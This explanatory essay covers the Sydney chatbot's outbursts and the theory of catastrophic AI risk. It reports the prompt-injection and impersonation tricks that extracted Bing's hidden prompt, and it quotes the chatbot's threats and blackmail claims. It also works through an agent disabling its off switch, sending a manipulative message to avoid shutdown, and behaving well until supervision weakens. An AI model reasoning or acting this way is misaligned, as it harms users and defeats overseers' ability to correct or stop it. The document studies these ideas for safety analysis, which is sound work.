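# Emotional Chatbot Outbursts and the Argument for Catastrophic AI Risk

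## What did Microsoft's Sydney chatbot do, and why did it become an image of AI danger?

Sydney was Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot it built into its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on a language model (a program that writes by predicting text) from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Within ten days of the launch, testers had collected messages in which it seemed to express anger, despair and romantic love. It scolded one user over what year it was, called another a threat, and told a newspaper columnist that he did not love his wife. Screenshots spread quickly, and Sydney became one of the most familiar images of dangerous AI.

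That picture fits awkwardly with the main argument for an AI catastrophe, in which a very capable system pursues some goal and gives human welfare no weight. Such a system could cause a catastrophe without anger or love. Whether Sydney helped the public understand that danger or drew attention away from it depends first on what the chatbot wrote and how journalists reported it.

Here, "outburst" means chatbot text that reads as strong emotion, whatever produces it. Verbs such as "threatens" and "declares" describe only the text Sydney produced.

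### The first ten days

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of Bing that could hold a conversation as well as return links. The company described the OpenAI model behind it as "more powerful than ChatGPT" and customized for search, and confirmed a month later that the model was GPT-4. Microsoft also promised safeguards against harmful content. At first, only selected testers could use the new Bing. Everyone else could join a waiting list, and a million people did so within 48 hours, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news.

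The hidden instructions came out the next day. Companies steer a chatbot partly with a prompt, text that the model processes before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to reveal its prompt by asking it to ignore previous instructions and write out what was at the beginning of the document. On Thursday Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Microsoft later confirmed that the list was genuine. The list gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose the name. The version von Hagen posted, reproduced in software developer Simon Willison's *Bing* (2023), also required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining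 and engaging".

The argument about the film began on 12 February, when a user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot answered that the film had not come out yet, because today was 12 February 2023 and the release date, 16 December 2022, was still in the future. When the user objected, the chatbot said that the year was 2022 after all, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and said that the user was wasting its time. In the Fortune article *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, Pringle (2023) reported the exchange, including the chatbot's closing demand that the user admit the mistake and apologize. In another conversation, shared on Reddit, a user pointed out that the chatbot could not remember earlier sessions. It replied that this made it feel "sad and scared" and asked why it had to be Bing Search.

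Von Hagen returned on 14 February. He asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. The chatbot ran a web search, found his posts about its instructions, and called him a potential threat. It said its rules mattered more than not harming him, promised to do him no harm "unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The text ended with a smiling emoji. Von Hagen's question had introduced the choice between the rules and his safety.

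The published wordings of the reply differ. Willison's copy describes von Hagen as a threat to the chatbot's "integrity and safety". TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* has "integrity and confidentiality", and The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* has "security and privacy". Tangermann, in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quoted another line, in which the chatbot would "probably choose" its own survival over von Hagen's. The most likely explanation is that several exchanges were circulating, since a language model generates each answer anew. If so, the chatbot was hostile in more than one exchange.

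That same evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for more than two hours. He described the experience in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). The Times also printed the whole transcript, so this is the best documented of the Sydney episodes.

The conversation began blandly, with the chatbot writing that it felt good about its rules and trusted the Bing team. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own, "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot included a disclaimer ("this is not the real me") and answered hypothetically, writing that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules, its users and the Bing team's control. It then wrote the lines that made the headlines,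 including "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". When Roose asked what destructive acts such a self might enjoy, the chatbot listed hacking, spreading propaganda and manipulating users. When he asked for something more extreme, it began to write about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and a Microsoft safety filter erased the message. The chatbot then asked him to drop the subject and called him pushy and manipulative.

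Later Roose told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and invited it to tell him a secret. It replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. For much of the next hour it kept returning to this, whatever he tried. It told him that his marriage was unhappy and that his Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to look for and then professed its love again.

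In the transcript, the declaration follows a long stretch of confidences, an apology, a reconciliation and an exchange of compliments, though Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". He did tell his readers that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The headline over the transcript, "I Want to Be Alive", left out the disclaimer and the conditional.

Other users reported hostile replies the same week. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot told him "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" and then deleted its messages. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien warned in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot might insult a user's looks or compare the user to Adolf Hitler, both of which it had done to him. In WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), a story from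 the American broadcaster NPR, O'Brien said he knew the chatbot could not think or feel, but its hostility had still unsettled him.

### What produced the text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that has learned to predict the next piece of text. In an example Willison borrowed, it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A chatbot does the same with a conversation. Ars Technica explained that the model processes the whole exchange, including the hidden prompt, as a single document and writes the continuation. Liu's trick worked because the secret instructions were at the start of that document.

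Developers make such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly human writing, including reference works, news, arguments on internet forums and stories about robots. After this stage, it can continue almost any kind of text in a matching voice, whether courteous or vicious. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. TIME compared this to giving a dog a treat for sitting. NPR described the chatbot as becoming more refined the more people used it, which confuses training with use. Arguing with testers did not train Sydney to be hostile, though the text of an argument could affect what it wrote next. Willison suspected at the time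 that Microsoft had relied on written instructions rather than the human feedback OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

A persona is the character that a language model presents in a conversation. Roose distinguished two, the moody Sydney and a cheerful one that he called Search Bing and compared to an erratic reference librarian. The same product produced both, and the rake exchange shows how quickly it could switch from one to the other and back. Users could also prompt it to produce other characters. *AI #1*, thezvi's newsletter roundup of that week's cases, recounts how Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, got an alter ego called Venom by asking Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite. A frightening persona is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do in another setting or under another prompt.

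Misalignment means that a system aims at, or reliably does, something its developers did not want. The definition does not involve feelings, so a polite shopping assistant that kept steering customers to the wrong product against its makers' wishes would be misaligned. Sydney was misaligned in a loose sense, since Microsoft did not want the outbursts and several testers could produce them, but it is much less clear that the model was aiming at anything. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers the Avatar quarrel in *Microsoft's Bing Failed to Fetch Movie Showtimes Results Due to Date Confusion*. An automatic classifier filed the quarrel under lack of capability or robustness and marked it unintentional.

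Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. A misaligned system does not necessarily pose this risk. Sydney could search the web and write replies, and according to its leaked rules, its action "is limited to the chat box". A catastrophe would require a system that could affect the world on a far larger scale.

### What Microsoft said and changed

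Microsoft treated the episode as a matter of product quality. A spokesperson told Fortune on 14 February that the company expected mistakes during a preview and relied on users to report them. The next evening, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of the feedback on the AI's answers was a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies out of line with "our designed tone". Microsoft said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend".

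Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had professed love. He called their conversation "part of the learning process" and said he was glad it had happened in the open, because nobody could have discovered such things in the laboratory. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the disturbing cases were "literally a handful" out of a million tester previews by then.

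Microsoft responded by limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It announced the limits in the next post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, and reported there that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Willison noted that by 17 February the chatbot was also declining to talk about itself. Soon afterwards Microsoft raised the session limit to six and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones.

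A failure can be rare in ordinary use and still be easy to bring about on purpose, so Mehdi's figure is consistent with the reporters' alarm. Most people asked about recipes and sports scores and never saw the Sydney persona. The Washington Post carried Microsoft's figure that 90 percent of chats had fewer than 15 messages, along with the observation that many people posting screenshots were probably trying to provoke the chatbot. Several reporters succeeded in provoking it within days. In remarks to the Associated Press that thezvi reprinted, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that the failures were just a matter of tone.

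### How the press told it

The journalists worked from much the same transcripts and screenshots and used similar language, but they disagreed about what there was to fear. This section includes *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end*, from the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, alongside coverage from larger outlets because so many readers encounter AI through product reviews.

| Article | Words for the conduct | Danger it described | Link to catastrophe |
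|---|---|---|---|
| Pringle, Fortune | "unhinged", "sad and scared", "existential crisis" | An unreliable product in preview | None |
| Roose, New York Times | "deeply unsettled", "dark fantasies", in love | AI that persuades people to do harm | Tentative: AI might "eventually" act dangerously itself |
| The Washington Post | "dark and combative alter-ego", "I feel scared" | Hasty release; defamed and distressed people | None |
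| Tom's Guide | "in love with you", "I want to be human" | A product unready for the public | A picture of HAL 9000 |
| TIME | "threatening users", "unstable personality", "alien" | Powerful systems that nobody understands or controls | Explicit: "existentially dangerous" |

Only one article in this small English-language sample, which cannot represent the whole press, argued that the episode had to do with catastrophe. The most common complaint was that Microsoft had rushed the release. The Post gave most of its space to critics of that kind. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI commentator, called the chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" and said it had no real idea what it was saying. Narayanan objected that it defamed living people, left users disturbed and sometimes suggested that they harm others, and he called the speed of the release irresponsible. The Conversation reported death threats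 and a marriage proposal, but focused on the concern that search engines of this kind would make truth harder to find.

Roose went further than most of his colleagues. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models, and suggested that their influence over people might be. He spent only half a sentence on the possibility that they would "perhaps" one day carry out dangerous acts of their own, and he stated that Sydney was not sentient. Readers probably remembered the transcript and his trouble sleeping afterwards more than his argument.

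TIME's article gives two accounts of the danger that do not fit together well. The first concerns Bing's personality. Bing combined impressive abilities with an unstable character and a capacity to threaten people, and the combination could become "incredibly dangerous". Von Hagen did not yet fear revenge from Bing, because its capabilities were limited. On this account, Bing was already hostile but was not yet capable enough to act on its hostility.

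The other account came from Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Leahy thought that words like malevolent, good and evil made little sense for a system so alien. He was troubled that engineers had connected to the internet a system that they did not understand and that was "clearly not doing what we want it to do". He called Sydney a "warning shot", and expected systems of its type to become dangerous to human existence as they got better at planning and at manipulating people. His argument was about misalignment and growing capability, and it would hold equally well if the chatbot had always been friendly. But the headline was about threats, so a hurried reader would have remembered those instead of his argument.

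Other coverage linked the chatbot to catastrophe through films and games, without an argument. HAL 9000, the computer in the Tom's Guide picture, kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Independent reported that when Elon Musk read that the chatbot had called itself perfect, he likened it to the AI in the 1994 video game *System Shock* that "goes haywire & kills everyone". Business Insider's Indian edition ran the headline "Skynet, anyone?", a reference to the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The AI newsletter item *Bing Unbound* said the chatbot "spoke like a classic Hollywood rogue AI".

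This resemblance was probably the main reason Sydney became an image of AI danger. Audiences already knew the character, so a single line of dialogue was enough to remind them of the rest of the plot. The lines were short, odd and easy to share, and they came from a household-name company's search engine. Willison's post collecting them drew over a million visitors, with help from a Musk tweet, as Willison (2023) reported nine days later in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. Von Hagen told TIME that people who had long warned about AI had seemed to others to have read too much science fiction, but that "more people are noticing" now that the technology was a consumer product. Some commentators used the attention to make their own arguments. The American Spectator's *Bing’s New AI Assistant Went Rogue* granted that the incident might not show AI taking over the world,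 but still cited it as a reason for far more people to work on AI safety.

### Later outbursts

Similar outbursts from other chatbots kept the image in circulation. In February 2024, users of Copilot, the successor to Bing's chat, got it to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Microsoft described the behavior as an exploit. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan, who was using it for homework about the problems of aging adults, that he was a burden on society and should "please die". CBS News reported the message, and Google called it a nonsensical response that broke its policies. That same month Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, looked back on Sydney as "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". In the summer of 2025, Gemini berated itself at length when it got stuck on programming tasks, in one case repeating dozens of times that it was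 a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, blamed an "annoying infinite looping bug". Each time, the company gave a technical or procedural explanation, but the screenshots people shared looked like a mind in distress or in a rage.

The stories of February 2023 portrayed a machine that resented its makers, longed to be free, and turned on people who crossed it. Roose reassured readers that the chatbot could only talk about its fantasies, and von Hagen felt safe because the tool was weak. Both reassurances implied that the chatbot's apparent desires would be dangerous if it could act on them. Someone who knew about AI risk only from these stories, and accepted that view, might well expect a dangerous AI to reveal itself by its temper and assume that a polite one was safe. A reader of the Post would more likely blame a company for releasing its product too early, and one who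 focused on Leahy's remarks would worry about controlling AI that has the power to do things nobody intended.

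## Why would an AI need no malice to cause a catastrophe?

In the main argument for an AI catastrophe, a capable AI kills people by using up things they need, or because they could stop it. This imagined AI is an indifferent optimizer, meaning that it pursues its goal and gives human welfare no weight. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out most of the argument between 2003 and 2012, long before any chatbot could produce an outburst like Sydney's, and some of them warned against picturing a dangerous AI as angry.

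Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, supplied the standard example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing the goal, and nobody involved wants anyone to suffer. Bostrom thought artificial minds need not have human motives, and he found it just as conceivable that a superintelligence would want only to serve humanity and have no desire to rebel.

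Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took up the theme in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) began with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, motives or character to something that may lack them. Humans evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they do the same with things that are not human, usually without noticing. He described an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the Earth, and the people still pictured it in strongly humanlike terms. He also cited Agent Smith, the program in *The Matrix* whose cool manner gives way to a very human disgust. In the chapter's most famous sentence, Yudkowsky wrote that "The AI does not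 hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

Around the same time, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, identified several tendencies that he expected in almost any sufficiently advanced system. Bostrom combined the main ideas into two theses in a 2012 paper. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

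### From a goal to a catastrophe

The argument starts with a system that has a goal. In a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions it considers most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. This definition does not mention feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book, that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, behaved as though it wanted to win but had no passion for chess. AI companies are now deliberately giving systems goals. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the supplement, they are trying to build agents, which use software tools to do more than write replies, because users want them and investors are excited about them.

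Omohundro went further and predicted that capable systems would come to act as if they were maximizing what economists call a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A self-improving AI would look for such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom (2012) was less sure, noting in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save itself some effort.

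The next claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If he is right, we can't count on the common hope that a clever enough machine would realize that paperclips are pointless and take up something worthwhile.

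In *Orthogonality*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person can work out how to make cubes very efficiently without finding them at all interesting. In another mind, the same calculations could drive its actions directly, and it would make cubes for no further reason. It could also "ace a written exam on ethics" by predicting what people consider right, but its answers would have no influence on what it did. Bryan Caplan, an economist debating Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge (Caplan, 2016).

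Bostrom argued that some of an AI's behavior can be predicted even if it could have almost any goal, because very different goals give reason for the same intermediate steps. He called this thesis instrumental convergence, and the steps he listed were self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derived much the same list from the example of a robot built to win as many chess games as possible. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would play less chess if its owners made it value checkers as well, so it has a reason to resist that change.

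Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and wrote that the robot would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". Bostrom thought "drive" was an unhelpful word because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that filing a tax return helps people with most of what they want in life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The sociopath comparison has a similar drawback because it suggests that the robot has a disturbed personality, which the rest of the argument does not require.

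A robot with these incentives and no unusual abilities would be a nuisance at most, so the argument also depends on a large advantage in capability. Yudkowsky thought that people underestimate intelligence because they picture a clever professor when they should be comparing humans with mice. Humans had no impressive claws or armor, but their intelligence eventually let them build tanks. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that the first superintelligence might have no rival and might be able to kill other agents, change their minds or block their interference. Even one that ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. By 2012 he had added that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it faces competitors of similar strength or lacks the technology to gather resources easily. He also wrote that strategy among several superintelligences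 raises complications "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

A sufficiently capable AI can cause harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Farmers who drain a marsh usually have nothing against the frogs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if powerful AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay in the same tradition, argues that even an indifferent AI could have a reason to kill people, because living things contain a lot of usable energy. Yudkowsky made the point to Caplan in economic terms: for a paperclip maximizer, leaving people alive has an opportunity cost.

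An AI could also kill people because they can switch it off, change its goal or build a rival to it. Bostrom writes in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky and Soares think that being useful as workers or trading partners would not save people, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem (supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*).

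### The off switch in numbers

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. Omohundro (2016) makes the same point using chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while some adults at his lectures angrily disputed it.

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. There is a 10 percent chance that someone will. The agent can disable the switch, but it would then achieve 2 fewer units.

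- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Disable the switch: 100 − 2 = 98

An agent that maximizes its goal disables the switch. Neither line of the calculation includes a term for hatred or love of life. In general, the agent will prevent a shutdown whenever the chance of one, multiplied by what the agent would lose, exceeds what it must give up to prevent it. With these figures, it would give up as many as 10 units to disable the switch, or disable it at any risk of shutdown above 2 percent.

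To account for human welfare, suppose that disabling the switch does 50 units of harm to people and that the agent subtracts this harm, multiplied by a weight *w*, from its score.

| Attitude to people | Weight *w* | Disable the switch | Leave it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some concern | 0.2 | 98 − 10 = 88 | 90 | Leaves it alone |
| Indifference | 0 | 98 | 90 | Disables it |
| Malice | −0.2 | 98 + 10 = 108 | 90 | Disables it |

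Omohundro's explanation of why his chess robot would kill fits the middle row. He wrote that nothing in its utility function "gives a negative weight to murder".

The indifferent agent and the malicious one both disable the switch here, but they would act differently if nobody were going to touch it. Leaving the switch alone would then score 100 for either agent. Disabling it would score only 98 for the indifferent agent, which would leave it alone, but 108 for the malicious agent, which would still disable it. An indifferent agent harms people only when doing so raises its score, which in principle makes it easier to deter.

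Capability matters because it changes how much the agent must give up to disable the switch. A weak system might have to give up 15 units, in which case it would leave the switch alone. Supervision has a similar effect. If the operators always shut the agent down when they catch an attempt, a detection rate above 8 percent is enough to make trying leave the agent worse off on average. So an indifferent agent under good supervision would behave well until the supervision weakened or the agent got better at evading it. Bostrom described a machine that cooperates while cooperation serves its goal, and whose behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it did not. A long record of courtesy would therefore be poor evidence about *w*.

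Russell proposed to change the calculation by making the machine uncertain about its own goal. Suppose the agent is trying to do what its operator wants, does not know exactly what that is, and believes that the operator will use the switch only when something has gone wrong. If carrying on in those 10 percent of cases would be worth −50, disabling the switch now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) − 2 = 83, compared with 90 for leaving it alone. The agent therefore has a reason to accept a shutdown even if it has no affection for anyone. But the scheme depends on the agent treating the operator's decision as information about its goal, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a neural network.

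### Feeling, display and indifference

Coverage of Sydney tended to conflate feeling an emotion, displaying one, and caring what happens to people. In humans these often go together, but not always. A debt collector can sound furious on the phone while feeling mostly bored. A surgeon may feel little during an operation and still care deeply whether the patient lives. The catastrophe argument depends only on how much an agent cares what happens to people, because that is what changes its choices.

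Feeling is the least important of these to the argument. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence will necessarily be conscious, and their account of how it would kill people does not depend on whether it is. They also reject the idea that future AIs will resent being overworked without pay and take revenge, even though it would support their conclusion. They argue that human vengefulness depends on particular brain circuitry, and that a machine can be highly intelligent without anything similar. They also warn against imagining a literal-minded machine that destroys humanity through a misunderstanding, because a superintelligence would know what its operators meant but would not care.

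A system that understands people that well could also imitate their feelings. An indifferent agent would display an emotion, as it would take any other action, if doing so raised its expected payoff. Suppose the agent in the example cannot reach the switch but can send its operator a message that halves the chance of a shutdown, from 10% to 5%, and that sending it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 unit. The expected payoff is then 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 94, compared with 90 if it sends nothing. The message might be a threat or a declaration of love, depending on the operator, so neither an outburst nor a show of affection by itself rules out an indifferent optimizer.

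Some agents might have reason to adopt a real preference for retaliation instead of only acting as if they had one. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent in a conflict could add to its own utility function a preference for retaliating against anyone who harmed it, even at a cost to itself. It could then reveal this to its opponents, who would have to take its threats seriously. Bostrom described a friendlier version, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. An agent that had adopted the preference for retaliation would no longer be indifferent to the people who harmed it. It would have a negative *w* for them, whether or not it felt anything, and would have acquired it for unemotional reasons. The line between an indifferent machine and a vengeful one is therefore less sharp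 than Yudkowsky's famous sentence suggests.

Sydney still probably wasn't a calculating optimizer in disguise. Its outbursts were a terrible plan for achieving anything, and within days Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges. A competent system that wanted to keep operating freely would have kept giving sensible advice. Because the outbursts predictably brought restrictions, they are some evidence against competent planning, though they reveal little about how the system would weigh human welfare if it could plan.

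### Objections from philosophers and scientists

Critics have attacked almost every step in the argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the argument's defenders of relying on a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that intelligence and motives will have almost no relationship in practice, so attempts to make AI safe are extremely unlikely to succeed. The modest claim is that a brilliant mind with a terrible goal is possible in theory. The criticism is fair against anyone who argues that way, but Bostrom explicitly said that his orthogonality thesis concerned logical possibility and implied nothing about how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this too. Their pessimism comes from a separate claim, which the orthogonality thesis does not support, that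 current training methods tend to produce complex, strange and unintended preferences.

Other critics doubt that programs have the drives Omohundro described. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, objects to treating existing AIs as goal-seekers whose ends justify any means. Chess programs give this objection some support. Deep Blue never tried to protect its power supply, because it searched only through chess positions. A system can try to prevent its own shutdown only if it can represent the off switch and do something about it. An agent that runs commands on the computers that host it meets this condition much more easily than a chess program does, so the objection is weaker against such agents than it was against the systems of 2008.

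Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this picture misrepresents intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she says that a person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or taking precautions against interference. The shutdown calculation partly supports her. On a coffee errand, the risk of interference might be one in a thousand, and giving up 2 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 would be foolish. But Bostrom pointed out that a strict maximizer might never consider even a small job finished. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking its work forever, because every check would make success slightly more certain, provided that checking did not require giving up anything it valued.

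People do not behave like this, since they have other things to do and settle for good enough. Mitchell's example shows that intelligence does not require maximizing, but not whether developers will build maximizers anyway. The behavior of current models, which a later section covers, is more relevant to that question. Mitchell also endorses the writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the single-minded AI really describes the large corporation. That comparison may help her opponents, because a company that poisons a river to save money is a familiar case of serious harm without hatred.

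Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave Quanta Magazine the standard argument when asked about survival instincts. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque foundation Ikerbasque, has a conflicting view of the mind. In his enactive approach, caring about anything begins with a body that must constantly maintain itself and might fail, as a living cell must take in nutrients without losing its boundary. Survival has to be the core goal, and other concerns grow from it. A machine with survival as its core goal might put off its work to avoid overheating.

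This objection is strong against Hinton's comment that AIs "want to survive like we do", but much weaker against the shutdown calculation, which requires only that a system choose its actions by their predicted results. Deep Blue, for example, chose its moves this way and protected its king without having any stake in the king's survival.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine convergence, asking what rational agents would tend to do if their basic desires were random. Such agents would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He found no similar bias toward self-preservation or the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The worked example assumed that running is worth 100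 to the agent and being off is worth nothing, but an agent with random desires might well prefer a world in which it is off.

A defender can reply that developers do not choose goals at random, but train agents to finish tasks, which an agent cannot do while switched off. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because developers also train their systems to follow instructions and to stop when told. Anyone who uses real training to explain why an AI would want to keep running has to consider that part of the training too.

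Researchers have also tried to prove convergence mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, the best strategy under most possible rewards is to keep options open. The reasoning is close to counting. If one door leads to a single room and another leads to ten, the second door is the better choice for most ways of placing a prize. Shutdown is like the first door because it leaves the agent with fewer options.

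David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results do not establish what people have used them to support. The ten-room example is certainly far from showing that an AI would cause human extinction. Power in the theorems means access to more states in a model, which an agent can have without taking anything from anyone. The theorems also describe optimal strategies, and a trained system may be far from optimal. Turner's result makes the incentive more precise, but the case for catastrophe still depends on informal arguments, above all about how strong the incentive would be in a real system and how far that system could act on it.

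Finally, the outcome depends heavily on how complete the AI's indifference is. Suppose a superintelligence could get a million units of its goal from the solar system but would lose ten of them by sparing the Earth. If it valued human survival at even eleven units, it would spare the Earth. In the dialogue that opens *Orthogonality*, one talking bird makes roughly this plea on behalf of things that aliens might not value, since indulging them "would be so cheap". The other bird answers that some minds would leave such things off their list of priorities entirely, rather than rank them low. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have that kind of mind, and think it unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

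Because of language models, it is harder to assume now than when the argument was first developed that an AI would be indifferent to people. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but pretraining on human writing might give it some concern for people as well as angry language. That concern might be shallow or misdirected. It might also be enough to prevent extinction but still allow a great deal of harm.

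## What makes a chatbot sound angry, lovesick or desperate?

Training on human writing might give a language model some concern for people, and it also teaches the model how people write when they are furious, infatuated or in despair. Whether the model then produces an outburst depends on how developers train it afterwards and on what happens in the conversation.

### From human writing to an outburst

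During pretraining, a model might have to predict the rest of a message that begins "After everything I did for you". To do this well, it has to have learned that such messages usually go on to list grievances and that the replies are often defensive. If two people on a forum have already insulted each other, a third insult is probably coming. A late-night confession quite often leads to a declaration of love. The model learns these patterns without anyone setting out to teach them, because they help it predict text, which is all that pretraining rewards.

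To predict text well, a model also has to work out what sort of person is writing. A base model, which has only been pretrained, does this from very slight evidence. A commenter in the forum discussion *Impressions from base GPT-4* (2023) called such a model "hyper-sensitive to the slightest nuance in your prompt". A hint of hostility in the prompt may be enough to make a base model continue in a hostile voice.

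Post-training makes one voice, usually a polite and useful one, much more likely than the rest, even when the user is rude. The same commenter thought that much of the point of human ratings was to "scrub away individuality", leaving a model that writes in roughly the same way whoever is asking. The model can probably still produce the other voices.

A conversation can make emotional outbursts probable again. The model's own replies become part of the text it continues, so one irritable answer makes another more likely. After ten rounds of bickering, most of that text is an argument. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft manager on the Bing project, gave much the same explanation on Twitter in 2023, writing that in long conversations the model got confused about who had said what and continued the pattern: "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". Sometimes it began predicting the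 user's next message instead of answering. Most people stopped after one to three exchanges, which is partly why Microsoft found the problem so late.

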